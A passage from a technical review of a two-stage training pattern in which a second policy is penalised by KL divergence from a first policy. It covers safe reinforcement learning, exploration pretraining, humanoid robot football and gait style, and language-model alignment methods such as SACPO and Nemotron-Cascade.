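| Variant | Who acted during training | Weight of the pull | Within the limit during training? | Resulting student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | Student, then guide after an unsafe step | Follows the safety weight | Yes | Safe and high-scoring |
| Fixed pull | As above | Constant | Yes | Learned more slowly |
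| Decaying pull | As above | Falls on a timetable | Yes | Learned more slowly |
| Student only | Student | Follows the safety weight | Not at first | Similar to the full method |
| Guide only | Guide | Follows the safety weight | Yes | Did not reach a safe optimal policy |

Early in training, safety came from the guide taking over. It's hard to say how much the penalty for leaving the guide contributed overall, because Yang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight but never removed it.

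The SaGui paper also did not test a student that starts as a copy of its guide and is penalised for leaving it. The pretrained baselines had no such penalty, and SaGui's penalised student started from scratch. Starting as a copy would make the divergence zero at the beginning of training, when the penalty alone was least effective.

### Penalising departures from an emergency procedure

Early violations also appeared in the experiments in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023). A local guide is a controller that engineers trust only in part of the environment, such as a routine for steering away from an edge. In the safety experiments, the guides were scripted emergency procedures, so there was no auxiliary reward. The second stage penalised the new policy for departing from the emergency action wherever the procedure applied. Daoudi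 and colleagues put this penalty into each policy update. They also tried putting it into the reward, but got poor results.

The agent was supposed never to enter a catastrophic state, even during training. But with most values of the penalty weight β, it entered one early in learning in most of the three environments. In a task of swinging up a pole on a moving cart, β = 0.5 kept the agent safe, but 1, 2 and 5 did not. Larger values should have been safer if the penalty were working as a constraint, and Daoudi and colleagues attribute the success at 0.5 to luck.

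This is probably because a penalty can change a policy only through training updates, and a new policy has not had any. They therefore compared the penalty with two designs that control the agent's actions directly. The first always takes the emergency action where the procedure applies. The second adds a learned correction to that action, with a cap on its size. Both kept the agent safe throughout training, the second as long as the cap was small enough. The scores below measure return over all of training, and a score of 1 would mean matching the best observed return from the start.

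| Task | No guide | Penalty | Emergency action | Emergency action with capped correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart and pole | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Point robot, circling | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Point robot, reaching a target | −0.29 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The penalty was more useful when mistakes were harmless. In three other tasks, the guide was a reinforcement-learning agent that Daoudi and colleagues had stopped halfway through training. Penalising departures from it raised the score from 0.73 to 0.90 in a task that involved catching a ball in a cup, and from 0.34 to 0.70 in a navigation task. It made almost no difference in the third task (0.72 without the guide, 0.71 with the penalty).

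### Pretraining on exploration alone

Much of the work on pretraining without a task rewards only exploration, not safety. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark, tested eight such methods on a simulated two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each method trained a policy on an exploration reward for up to 2 million steps. Training then continued from that policy's network for 100,000 steps on one of 12 tasks, with no divergence penalty.

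The best methods reached 40–70% of the return that an ordinary algorithm achieves after 2 million steps of training on the task itself. When the agents received exact positions and speeds, starting from a random network worked about as well as most pretraining methods. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining either did not help or made the results worse. Laskin and colleagues suggested that better fine-tuning methods might solve part of the problem.

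More exploration did not reliably produce a better starting point, then. A theoretical result helps to explain why. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine asked which first policy is best if the task is unknown and adaptation has a price. They describe each policy by its state occupancy ρ, the share of time it spends in each state. As Schubert, Benjamins and colleagues (2022), in *POLTER*, restate it, the quantity to minimise is

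worst-case regret + KL( ρ* ‖ ρ )

where ρ belongs to the first policy and ρ* to the policy after adaptation. Regret is the gap between the adapted policy's return and the best possible return, and "worst-case" means that an adversary picks the task. The KL term is the price of adapting.

Geometrically, if each policy's occupancy is a point in space, the achievable points form a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies. For any reward that depends on the state, at least one corner is optimal. The adversary can pick any corner, so the best starting point is somewhere in the middle, where the farthest corner is as close as possible.

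Skill-discovery methods can find such a point. They train a set of skills, each labelled z, and try to make them easy to tell apart by the states they visit. Formally, they maximise the mutual information I(s; z), which measures how much the robot's state reveals about which skill it is using. A standard theorem from information theory states that

max over p(z) of I(s; z) = min over ρ of max over z of KL( ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ )

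where p(z) is how often the robot uses each skill. The ρ that solves the right-hand side is the average occupancy of the skills, weighted by the p(z) that solves the left.

Suppose a delivery robot will get one of two jobs. In one, it stays in the lobby all the time. In the other, it serves the upper floor but spends half its time in the lobby, where it has to collect parcels.

| First policy's time in the lobby | Cost of adapting to the lobby job | Cost of adapting to the upstairs job | Worst case |
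| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The best preparation is to spend 80% of the time in the lobby, because both jobs need it. The robot can do this by practising the lobby job in 60% of episodes and the upstairs job in the rest. An exploration reward based on the entropy of the robot's states would instead favour dividing its time equally, because that covers the building most evenly.

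This result doesn't directly identify the best first policy for the two-stage recipe, because it assumes a penalty on changes in occupancy, whereas the recipe's divergence penalty applies to changes in action probabilities.

### Averaging the explorer's history

Exploration rewards also change during training. Once a corridor becomes familiar, it stops earning reward, and the policy shifts towards less familiar places. The final policy may therefore reflect very little of what the robot did earlier in training. In *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025), policies trained on a curiosity reward explored simulated mazes widely, but the final versions often stayed close to a single route.

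To deal with this, Schubert and colleagues saved copies of the policy at intervals during pretraining, treated each copy as a skill, and penalised the current policy for diverging from the average of the copies. On the 12 benchmark tasks, this improved the performance of several exploration methods by 19% on average and by up to 40%. The penalty applied only in stage one, so the gain came from a better first policy and not from staying close to it afterwards.

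Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a second policy to reproduce all of the explorer's recorded actions. The explorer is a simple policy that draws each action from a bell curve. The second is a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps to produce an action. A similar diffusion model of the visited states provides the exploration reward. Its errors are larger in rarely visited states, so the explorer gets more reward for going there. In the largest maze, the explorer covered 71% of the area, compared with 59% for the best earlier method.

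Fine-tuning uses the diffusion policy as the reference for a KL penalty. This first policy learned by imitating an explorer, and only the explorer trained on an auxiliary reward. Each round of fine-tuning estimates the current policy's Q-function, including future penalties, and then applies the exponential tilt to the first policy. Ying and colleagues prove that no round lowers the penalised objective, and that the policy converges to the optimum under certain regularity conditions.

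The practical algorithm is looser. It estimates Q with implicit Q-learning, which discourages actions missing from the data, and the update contains the task reward but no explicit divergence term. It then trains a second network to steer the noise removal towards actions with high Q-values, and a new diffusion policy to reproduce the result.

They penalise leaving the first policy because fine-tuning is limited. They argue that the best β would be 0 with unlimited fine-tuning, and that with none the robot should keep its first policy. They used β = 1/3 for 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, and values of 1/2 and 1/4 gave similar results on the four-legged robot.

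In tests on 16 tasks, the penalised diffusion policy did better than four other methods for fine-tuning diffusion policies, but worse than the simple explorer, which Ying and colleagues fine-tuned with an ordinary algorithm and no penalty. Their main result came from this explorer, which scored 0.80 relative to an agent trained for 2 million steps on the task, compared with 0.71 for the best earlier method. They suggest that 100,000 steps may be too few for the diffusion policy.

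The 2025 version gives the penalised policy's score on each task. The table shows averages over the four tasks for each robot. All the first policies trained on exploration, either directly or by imitating an explorer.

| Method | Penalty in stage two? | Walker | Four-legged robot | Robot arm | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity reward | No | 606 | 599 | 105 | 167 |
| Skill discovery | No | 728 | 621 | 146 | 133 |
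| Diffusion policy, 2025 version | Yes | 601 | 710 | 150 | 155 |
| Simple explorer, 2026 version | No | 685 | 778 | 179 | 190 |

The penalised policy did best of the first three methods on the four-legged robot and the arm, but it was well behind skill discovery on the walker. These differences don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the methods also differ in exploration reward and type of policy. The two versions of the diffusion method used different exploration rewards, so the gap between the last two rows has several possible causes. A run of the diffusion policy with β at zero would have been more informative, but the published comparison of β values goes no lower than 1/4.

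### What a first policy can pass on without knowing the task

The penalty can pass on preferences that hold across tasks, such as braking before a hazard or keeping one's balance. One first policy (the guide) can therefore help train many later policies (the students), which is why Yang and colleagues exclude the guide's training from their measure of efficiency.

The penalty passes on what the first network learned about interpreting its sensors only through the resulting actions. This matters for robots that learn from camera images. In the benchmark by Laskin and colleagues, starting from a random network was competitive when agents received exact positions, but much less so when they received images. The pretrained agents in that benchmark kept their network, including the part that processes images. A new network connected to the first policy only by a penalty would have to learn to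 process images from scratch.

If the goal is missing from the first policy's inputs, that policy cannot steer towards it, and the penalty then discourages the second policy from consistently taking any one route. Suppose a delivery robot must pass ten junctions, and the first policy turns left or right with equal probability at each. Only one of the 1,024 possible routes leads to the correct door. Taking it every time incurs a total penalty of 10β log 2, or about 6.9β. If the delivery earns 5 points, the optimal second policy takes the correct route only 13% of the time when β is 1, but 96% of the time when β is 0.5.

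Reducing β during training solves this problem, but it also removes the guide's influence on safety. SaGui can do without that influence because its student has its own cost limit. The plain recipe has no such limit, so if β fell to zero, a delivery robot would be trained to avoid collisions only when they delayed a parcel.

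## How is the pattern used to keep movement skills and style?

Engineers who train walking robots use a first policy to preserve both skills and style. Skills such as getting up after a fall help with the task but are hard to discover from the task reward alone, while style, such as swinging the arms while walking, may earn no task reward. Once a football-playing robot can get up, the divergence penalty can fade to zero, because the reward for scoring goals already favours getting up. But the penalty has to stay to preserve the arm swing, because the robot can score just as well with stiff arms.

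### Football drills as first policies

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play football in teams of two. Each body has 56 joints to control, and a reward for winning matches gives little guidance on how to run or kick, so the researchers trained the players in three stages.

Liu and colleagues first trained policies to imitate short clips from 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion capture of human footballers. They then compressed these policies into a single network, the motor module. It takes the body's current state and a "motor intention", a list of 60 numbers that describes the movement to make over the next few moments, and outputs a target position for every joint. The researchers froze this module, and all their later policies choose the 60 numbers instead of controlling the joints directly.

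The second stage used reinforcement learning on four drills, each with its own auxiliary reward. The players had to follow a moving target, dribble the ball alongside one, shoot at goal within three touches, or kick the ball to a distant spot. The reward for following a target, for example, is 1 at the target and falls to 0.37 two metres away.

The resulting experts took the drill's target as an input, but a match has no such target. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a "drill prior" for each drill to reproduce the expert's actions without that input. The dribbling prior still dribbles, but in no particular direction. The four frozen priors are the first policies here, and they were trained to imitate experts that had been trained by reinforcement learning on auxiliary rewards.

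In the third stage, the players maximised

E[ match rewards ] − β · E[ KL( π ‖ w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + w₄μ₄ ) ]

where μ₁ to μ₄ are the drill priors and the weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. The players trained in populations of 16. From time to time, the weakest player copied another's network and took over some of its settings, with random changes. This process tuned β and the four weights along with the learning rate and the sizes of the match rewards.

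The penalty compares the player with a mixture of the priors because a footballer has to switch between skills. Suppose there are only two priors, with equal weights. At some moment the dribbling prior taps the ball with probability 0.99, while the shooting prior kicks it hard with probability 0.99. A player who kicks hard with probability 0.99 has a divergence of 0.64 from the mixture. Averaging two separate KL penalties would instead give 2.25, because the player's behaviour is so far from the dribbling prior. In general, a player who copies prior i exactly has a divergence of at most −log wᵢ, where wᵢ is that prior's weight. With four equal weights, this limit is 1.39.

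The trained players switched between priors. Over an hour of play, their behaviour was closest on average to the prior for following, but as they prepared to kick, it shifted away from that prior and towards the three ball-handling priors.

### Why the penalty compares motor intentions

The KL divergence in this objective is between distributions over the 60-number motor intentions, not over joint positions or torques. This is partly because the player's network outputs a bell curve over intentions, which makes the divergence easy to calculate. The motor module turns that curve into a complicated distribution over joint commands. Little is lost by comparing intentions, because the player and the priors all use the same module. By a standard result in information theory, their joint commands therefore can't diverge by more than their intentions do.

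There is also a practical reason to apply the penalty to motor intentions rather than joint commands. A soft penalty limits how far a player departs from the priors but not in which direction. A random change to the 56 joint commands usually produces a twitch, while a random change to a motor intention is more likely to produce another coordinated, human-like movement, because the motor module learned only from such movements. Liu and colleagues use this argument to explain why they train the players on motor intentions, and it applies equally to the penalty. They did not test a penalty on joint commands, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

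### Football without the drills

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of training the match players, with three independent populations for each. All used the same motor module.

| Penalty towards drill priors? | Match rewards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Goals, running to the ball, moving the ball towards goal | Best players, with similar results in all three populations |
| Yes | Goals only | Scored, but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall |
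| No | Goals, running to the ball, moving the ball towards goal | Rolled along the floor in two populations; in the third, fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
| Yes | As in the first row, plus two rewards for teamwork | Good, but weaker than the first row |

The third row shows that human-like movements from the motor module were not enough, because the players still had to discover that running is better than rolling, which is easier to learn. The last row illustrates how hard it is to fix behaviour by adding rewards. With the teamwork rewards, the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly.

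This experiment removed both the drills and the penalty at once. Liu and colleagues did not test match-play training that started from a copy of a drill expert but had no penalty, so some of the benefit may come from practising the drills itself.

### Teachers that a real robot outgrew

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on a real robot, a 51-centimetre humanoid with 20 joints that plays one-against-one soccer. They trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on the robot without further training.

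The first stage used reinforcement learning to train two policies, or teachers. The get-up teacher earned reward for matching poses from the manufacturer's scripted routine for standing up. The soccer teacher earned reward mainly for scoring against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately, and an episode ended whenever the teacher fell. The soccer teacher's reward is nearly the same as the main reward in stage two, so the get-up teacher is the closer match to training on an auxiliary reward.

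In stage two the robot played against earlier versions of itself. At each update, the new policy maximised

(1 − λ) · E[ Q(s,a) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_teacher )

where the teacher is the soccer policy if the robot is upright and the get-up policy otherwise. The divergence is between distributions over target positions for the joints. Dividing by 1 − λ shows that the penalty weight β is λ/(1 − λ). It is 1 when λ is 0.5 and 9 when λ is 0.9, and at λ = 1 the robot simply imitates the teacher.

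Each teacher has its own λ, which rises towards 1 while the robot's predicted return is below a set threshold and falls to 0 once the return exceeds it. From then on, the robot trains on the main reward alone. Haarnoja and colleagues did this so that the robot could outperform its teachers and learn its own transitions between them.

The Q-functions in this formula and in the training of the simulated football players count future rewards but not future penalties, so neither method has exactly the same optimum as a sum of main and auxiliary rewards. Ignoring future penalties did considerable harm in Li and colleagues' parking task, but it may matter less here because the penalty is only temporary.

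Without the teachers, training failed with both rewards. With a reward based only on goals scored and conceded, the robot rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. With the full reward, which included a penalty for being on the ground, it got up and then stood still, even though the reward also favoured walking forward and towards the ball. As in the simulated football, the comparison removed the teachers altogether, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from practising the skills first and how much came from the penalty for departing from the teachers.

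With the teachers, the real robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the manufacturer's scripted controller, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. When it had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation.

In long matches, the robot used a wide range of gaits but got up in much the same way each time. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the get-up teacher steered learning towards one way of getting up, although the final policy was free to adopt another. If so, a temporary penalty can have a permanent effect by determining which local optimum training reaches, as long as the main reward doesn't then move the policy away from it.

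### Style collapse

When the goal is to keep a style, the main reward often does pull the robot away from it. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to walk like people while obeying a joystick. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher to track about three hours of human motion capture. They then trained a first policy to imitate the teacher from the robot's own sensors and a velocity command, without the recordings as input.

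This first policy walked naturally but fell on commands that are rare in human walking, such as moving sideways while turning. Further training on a reward for following arbitrary commands would fix the falls, but Zhang, Kang and colleagues warn that it typically causes "style collapse", in which the robot replaces its natural movements with ones that follow the commands slightly better.

Their remedy is to continue training the first policy without a divergence penalty. In half of the simulated environments, the policy receives the main reward for following random commands, while in the other half it still receives the auxiliary reward for matching the human recordings. Because a single network learns both tasks, the style it practises on recorded commands can carry over to unfamiliar ones.

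They tested five ways of dividing the environments, all starting from the same first policy:

- With every environment devoted to commands, the robot soon lost its style. Its torso wobbled and its arms swung unnaturally as it walked forwards and backwards.
- With every environment devoted to the recordings, it fell when told to step sideways.
- In between, more environments for the recordings generally meant better style and less accurate responses to commands. Zhang, Kang and colleagues chose an even split.

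The first of these results is direct evidence that a warm start alone does not preserve style. With the even split, a simulated robot's joint angles differed from the human recordings by an average of 0.055 radians (about 3 degrees), compared with 0.033 for the teacher, which had access to the recordings. The robot no longer fell on any of the tested commands. It followed commands about as accurately as a policy trained without human data, but was slower to reach high speeds.

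Other precautions probably helped too. A new value function's poor early estimates can quickly damage a good policy. Zhang, Kang and colleagues therefore trained the value function for 5,000 rounds before letting the policy change, and then used a low learning rate. They also started each command episode from a recorded pose that suited the command.

They did not try a KL penalty towards the first policy. A fixed penalty would also have discouraged the robot from changing its behaviour in situations where the first policy fell over.

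### Training both policies at once

A first policy can also keep learning without turning into the second. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, train two policies side by side from scratch. A tracking policy earns an auxiliary reward for following human motion recordings, and a task policy earns the main reward. Each can also pay a penalty for diverging from the other. For the task policy, the objective is

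E[ task rewards ] − β · KL( ρ_task ‖ ρ_track )

where each ρ is a policy's state occupancy. The penalty therefore concerns the poses and speeds the robot passes through, not the commands it sends to its joints.

These distributions have no formula, so a second network, the discriminator, estimates how they differ. It takes three consecutive steps of movement and outputs the probability D that they came from the tracking policy. If it is well trained, log( D / (1 − D) ) equals log( ρ_track / ρ_task ), and adding this amount to the task policy's reward at each step is equivalent to subtracting the KL penalty. A movement three times as common under the tracking policy as under the task policy has D = 0.75 and adds 1.10 to the reward.

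In practice, Zhang, Luo and colleagues shift and scale this reward and cut it off at zero. Movements less than about one-seventh as common under the tracking policy all earn nothing. This softens the penalty further, because a task policy that needs a very unusual movement loses only a limited amount of reward for it.

Earlier methods compare the task policy directly with human recordings that software has fitted to the robot's body. The fitted recordings often contain impossible details, such as feet that slide or sink into the floor. A discriminator can use these details to recognise the recordings every time, and its reward then gives the task policy little guidance. The tracking policy runs in the simulator, so it can produce only movements that the simulated robot can make.

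Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn that if the penalties are too strong, the two policies may match each other while neither does its job. They tested this on a running motion. They rewarded the task policy only for resembling the tracking policy, and gradually replaced the tracking policy's own reward with one for resembling the task policy. The task policy still ran accurately when the resemblance reward made up 90% of the tracking policy's reward. At 100%, both policies failed, which is unsurprising because neither had any reward for running.

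For the real robot, a 1.5-metre humanoid, they avoided the problem by setting the tracking policy's penalty weight to 0 and the task policy's to 1, so the tracking policy learned independently of the task policy. The robot climbed a 0.56-metre box, higher than the 0.40-metre box in the recording. The main reward covered only raising its body and getting its feet on top, so the climbing technique must have come mostly from the tracking policy. In simulation, an earlier method that used the recordings directly failed to learn this task. In simulated walking, where both methods worked, the new method used 10–51% less mechanical work per metre, depending on speed.

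They also tried a frozen tracking policy, which is closer to the two-stage recipe. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the running motion, then rewarded the second policy only for matching it. The match was best when the frozen policy added a little randomness to its actions. Without randomness, it visited such a narrow set of states that the discriminator could easily tell the two policies apart, and with too much, it could no longer run.

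### What separates the four designs

| | First policy in stage two | Where divergence is measured | Auxiliary reward in stage two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated football | Frozen | Motor intentions, in each state | Drill rewards gone, though some match rewards resemble them |
| Real-robot soccer | Frozen, with a penalty that fades to zero | Target joint positions, in each state | Get-up reward gone; most of the soccer teacher's reward kept |
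| HuMBLE | Becomes the second policy | Nowhere | Kept in half of the environments |
| PDM | Still learning, as a separate policy | States visited | Kept for the tracking policy only |

Freezing the first policy preserves the behaviour it learned, including its mistakes. Haarnoja and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the penalty fade, which is reasonable for getting up because a robot on the ground can't score properly. The same schedule would probably fail for arm swing, since HuMBLE's robot lost its style once it trained on commands alone.

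What the second policy can change without penalty depends on where the divergence is measured. A robot carrying a heavy box needs different joint commands to keep its usual gait. Penalising divergence in visited states allows that adjustment, which a penalty on joint commands would discourage.

If the auxiliary reward is still available, engineers can check directly whether the policy has kept the style and continue training with that reward, as in HuMBLE. This requires the motion recordings and a simulator to replay them in, whereas a divergence penalty needs only the first policy.

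## How is the pattern used in language models?

The divergence penalty needs only the first policy, so it suits developers who download a trained language model and seldom get the rewards and data used to train it. SACPO, a 2024 algorithm, follows the two-stage pattern closely. It trains on one objective, then on a second while penalising divergence from the policy produced by the first stage. Other systems also train on several rewards in turn, but they measure divergence from the original model or drop the penalty.

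### Helpfulness first, safety second

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, set out to make a chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping its average safety above a threshold b. If r(x, y) is the helpfulness of answer y to prompt x, and g(x, y) is its safety, the task is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ g(x, y) ] ≥ b

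Here π_ref is the starting model, which developers trained to reproduce example answers.

As in SaGui, a weight λ on safety can take the place of the limit, which turns the reward into r + λ · g. At the right weight, λ*, the solution also respects the limit. Such a weight exists as long as some policy clears the threshold with room to spare, and a model that refuses every risky request would normally do so. Wachi and colleagues prove that the solution is

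π*(y|x) = π_r(y|x) · exp( λ* · g(x, y) / β ) / Y(x)

where π_r is the best policy for helpfulness alone, under the same penalty towards π_ref, and Y(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the tilting formula again, with π_r as the reference and β/λ* as the penalty weight. If β is 0.1 and λ* is 2, the stage-two weight is 0.05. Of two answers that π_r gives equally often, one that is safer by 0.1 then becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other.

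A soft penalty can therefore meet a hard limit on average safety if the first stage is fully trained and the engineers know λ*. The theorem treats a whole answer as one decision, so it avoids the complications of long tasks. Engineers can also train on the two objectives in either order, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

Neither stage of SACPO needs reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one (y_w) to the other (y_l). In stage two it minimises

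−log σ( (β/λ) · log( π(y_w|x) / π_r(y_w|x) ) − (β/λ) · log( π(y_l|x) / π_r(y_l|x) ) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss has no separate penalty term, but its derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective, and the frozen π_r appears in both ratios. The reference in stage two is therefore the stage-one policy. They also tried KTO, a similar method that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer.

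The experiments started from a version of Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The training data contained more than 30,000 expert judgements, with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. It judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 provocative ones.

When the second stage used DPO to train for safety, it made the model much safer and slightly less helpful. The resulting model was both safer and more helpful than one trained with Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to optimise both objectives at once. The two methods differ in training algorithm as well as number of stages, so the comparison doesn't show that staging caused the improvement. The algorithm clearly mattered, because using KTO instead of DPO for the safety stage gave much worse results.

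Training for safety first gave results broadly comparable to training for helpfulness first, as the theorem predicts, but with some gaps, most noticeably when β/λ was 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suggest that imperfect optimisation or the model's limited capacity may be responsible. Their settings could also explain part of the difference, because the two orders had different objectives. They used β = 0.1 when helpfulness came first and β = 0.01 when safety came first, so helpfulness had a weight of 1/β = 10 in every helpfulness-first run but 100 in the safety-first run with the most noticeable gap.

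Finding λ* is hard because measurements of a chatbot's safety are noisy, and each new value of λ requires another training run. Wachi and colleagues instead trained one model with a deliberately high λ, then averaged its parameters with those of the helpfulness-only model. Changing the proportions shifted the balance between helpfulness and safety without further training. Averaging these two models also worked better than averaging a helpfulness-only model with a safety-only one.

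Their theoretical bounds on lost helpfulness and on the shortfall in safety grow exponentially with the errors in the learned objectives divided by β, so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes the bounds looser. They did not establish whether the method works on models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Folding both stages into one loss

If a formula gives the ideal first policy, engineers may not need to train it. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, use this idea to combine users' preferences with auxiliary rewards that a developer chooses, such as simple language. Their ideal first policy is

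π_aux(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( α · A(x, y) / β )

where A(x, y) is how far an answer's auxiliary reward exceeds the level expected for that prompt, and α here is the weight of the auxiliary reward, not a temperature. They then train a single model on a standard preference objective minus γ · KL(π_aux ‖ π), where γ is the penalty weight.

Here the two policies swap places in the KL divergence, so it averages over answers from π_aux. This reversed penalty is large when the new policy rarely or never does something that the first policy did. For the delivery robot that always brakes, the penalty is infinite instead of 0.11, because the first policy kept its speed one time in ten and the new policy never does.

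The reversal makes the calculation easy. Only one part of the divergence depends on the new model, namely the average of log π(y|x) over answers from π_aux. Badrinath and colleagues estimate it from answers already in the training data, giving each a weight of exp( α · A / β ). If α/β is 1, an answer with an advantage of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of −1. The full objective becomes

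preference objective + γ · E[ exp( α · A(x, y) / β ) · log π(y|x) ]

The second term is ordinary imitation of example answers, with more weight on those that score well on the auxiliary reward. The substitution assumes that the answers in the data resemble those π_ref would give.

This method has no second stage. Its penalty is defined relative to a stage-one policy that exists only as a formula. The preference objective, KTO in the main experiments, separately pulls the policy towards the starting model.

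Badrinath and colleagues trained five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The auxiliary reward combined a safety classifier's ratings with a small bonus for text at or below a ninth-grade reading level. The table gives averages over the five models. A win means GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the answer marked as preferred in the data, and a violation means the classifier rated the model's answer less safe than the marked one.

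| Training | Wins | Violations on the riskiest 10% of prompts | Reading grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 29.4% | 36.2% | 7.6 |
| KTO, preferences only | 20.2% | 45.7% | 9.1 |
| Offline reinforcement learning on both rewards | 29.4% | 37.1% | 8.3 |
| Unified method | 32.3% | 28.2% | 7.5 |

The unified method did best on all three measures, although the starting model's language was already almost as simple. Some of the gain over KTO may come from imitating ordinary answers. KTO made the smaller models ramble, often at five to ten times the normal length, and imitation would discourage that regardless of the auxiliary reward. None of the competing methods trained the first policy as a separate stage, so the results don't show whether combining the stages hurts performance.

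### Five rewards in a row, with no penalty

A much longer sequence of stages appears in the work of Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*. This group at the chipmaker NVIDIA started from models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained them on example answers, and then ran five stages of reinforcement learning:

1. Human feedback, with a reward from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on people's preferences
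2. Precise instructions, such as word limits, with a reward from an automatic checker
3. Mathematics, with a reward for correct final answers
4. Competitive programming, with a reward for passing every test
5. Software engineering, with a reward for bug fixes that resemble a human programmer's

Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. Wang and colleagues set the weight of the KL term to zero in every stage, so no stage penalises divergence from that starting model, and the later stages have no reference model.

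The table follows the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer either directly or after written reasoning. All scores are out of 100.

| After training on | Answer quality (ArenaHard) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example answers | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
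| Human feedback | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Precise instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The largest loss came in the first stage, when the score for following precise instructions fell by 20.7 points. Wang and colleagues explain that the preference model rewards qualities that can conflict with strict instructions, and that the two kinds of prompt overlap. The next stage raised the score above its earlier level, but only because it trained that ability. Later losses were small, with answer quality ending 2.2 points below its peak and mathematics 1.8 points below. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the later changes to variation between tests and between saved versions of the model.

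The researchers had to keep the second stage from undoing the first. The automatic checker gives full marks to a badly written summary if it is short enough, and early runs with this reward alone lowered answer quality. For models that always reason before answering, the researchers therefore kept the preference reward in stage two. An answer that breaks an instruction scores 0, and one that follows the instructions scores between 1 and 2, depending on its quality. This resembles HuMBLE, the walking robot that continued to practise on human recordings. Answer quality still fell by 3.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version of these models.

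For the model in the table, they instead ran the second stage only in the mode without written reasoning. Running the instruction stage before the human-feedback stage gave much worse results.

Wang and colleagues offer several reasons why the model lost so little overall. It learns from its own answers, so it keeps practising old behaviour that still earns reward. The rewards also overlap, since correct and concise answers help in most subjects. Finally, they kept the prompts for different stages distinct and trained general skills before specialised ones. These explanations are plausible, but the stage-by-stage scores don't test them separately.

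The researchers tested a KL penalty in the human-feedback stage, using the frozen starting model as the reference. A run with a small penalty (β = 0.001) and two other stabilising measures scored 90.0 for answer quality and 73.8 for mathematics, while a run without any of the three scored 91.0 and 75.0. They now recommend the penalty only when training becomes unstable. The comparison covers only the first stage, so it doesn't show whether a penalty in later stages for leaving the earlier policy would have prevented the small losses.

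The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), moves training on precise instructions to the start and training on human feedback to a later stage. Between them it adds on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match teacher models' predictions on them. This stage is meant to combine specialised skills in one policy and reduce the loss of performance, so the developers evidently still saw such losses as a problem.

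### How far can task training move safety?

Many developers start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and then train it on mathematics or code. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) asked how much such training reduces safety. They studied verifiable rewards, which a program can check, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained on only one reward, so the starting model, which is the reference in their objective, takes the place of the first policy. They did not train the starting model on a safety reward themselves.

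Their theory groups answers by the approach that the model takes. Approach R has a probability g(R) of giving a correct answer and s(R) of giving a safe one. Training tilts the reference towards successful approaches by the factor w(R) = exp( g(R)/β ), and for any prompt the change in the average safety rate is at most

| Cov( s(R), w(R) ) | / E[ w(R) ]

where both the covariance and the average are taken under the reference model. The bound is in fact exact for each prompt, since dividing E[ s · w ] by E[ w ] gives the new safety rate.

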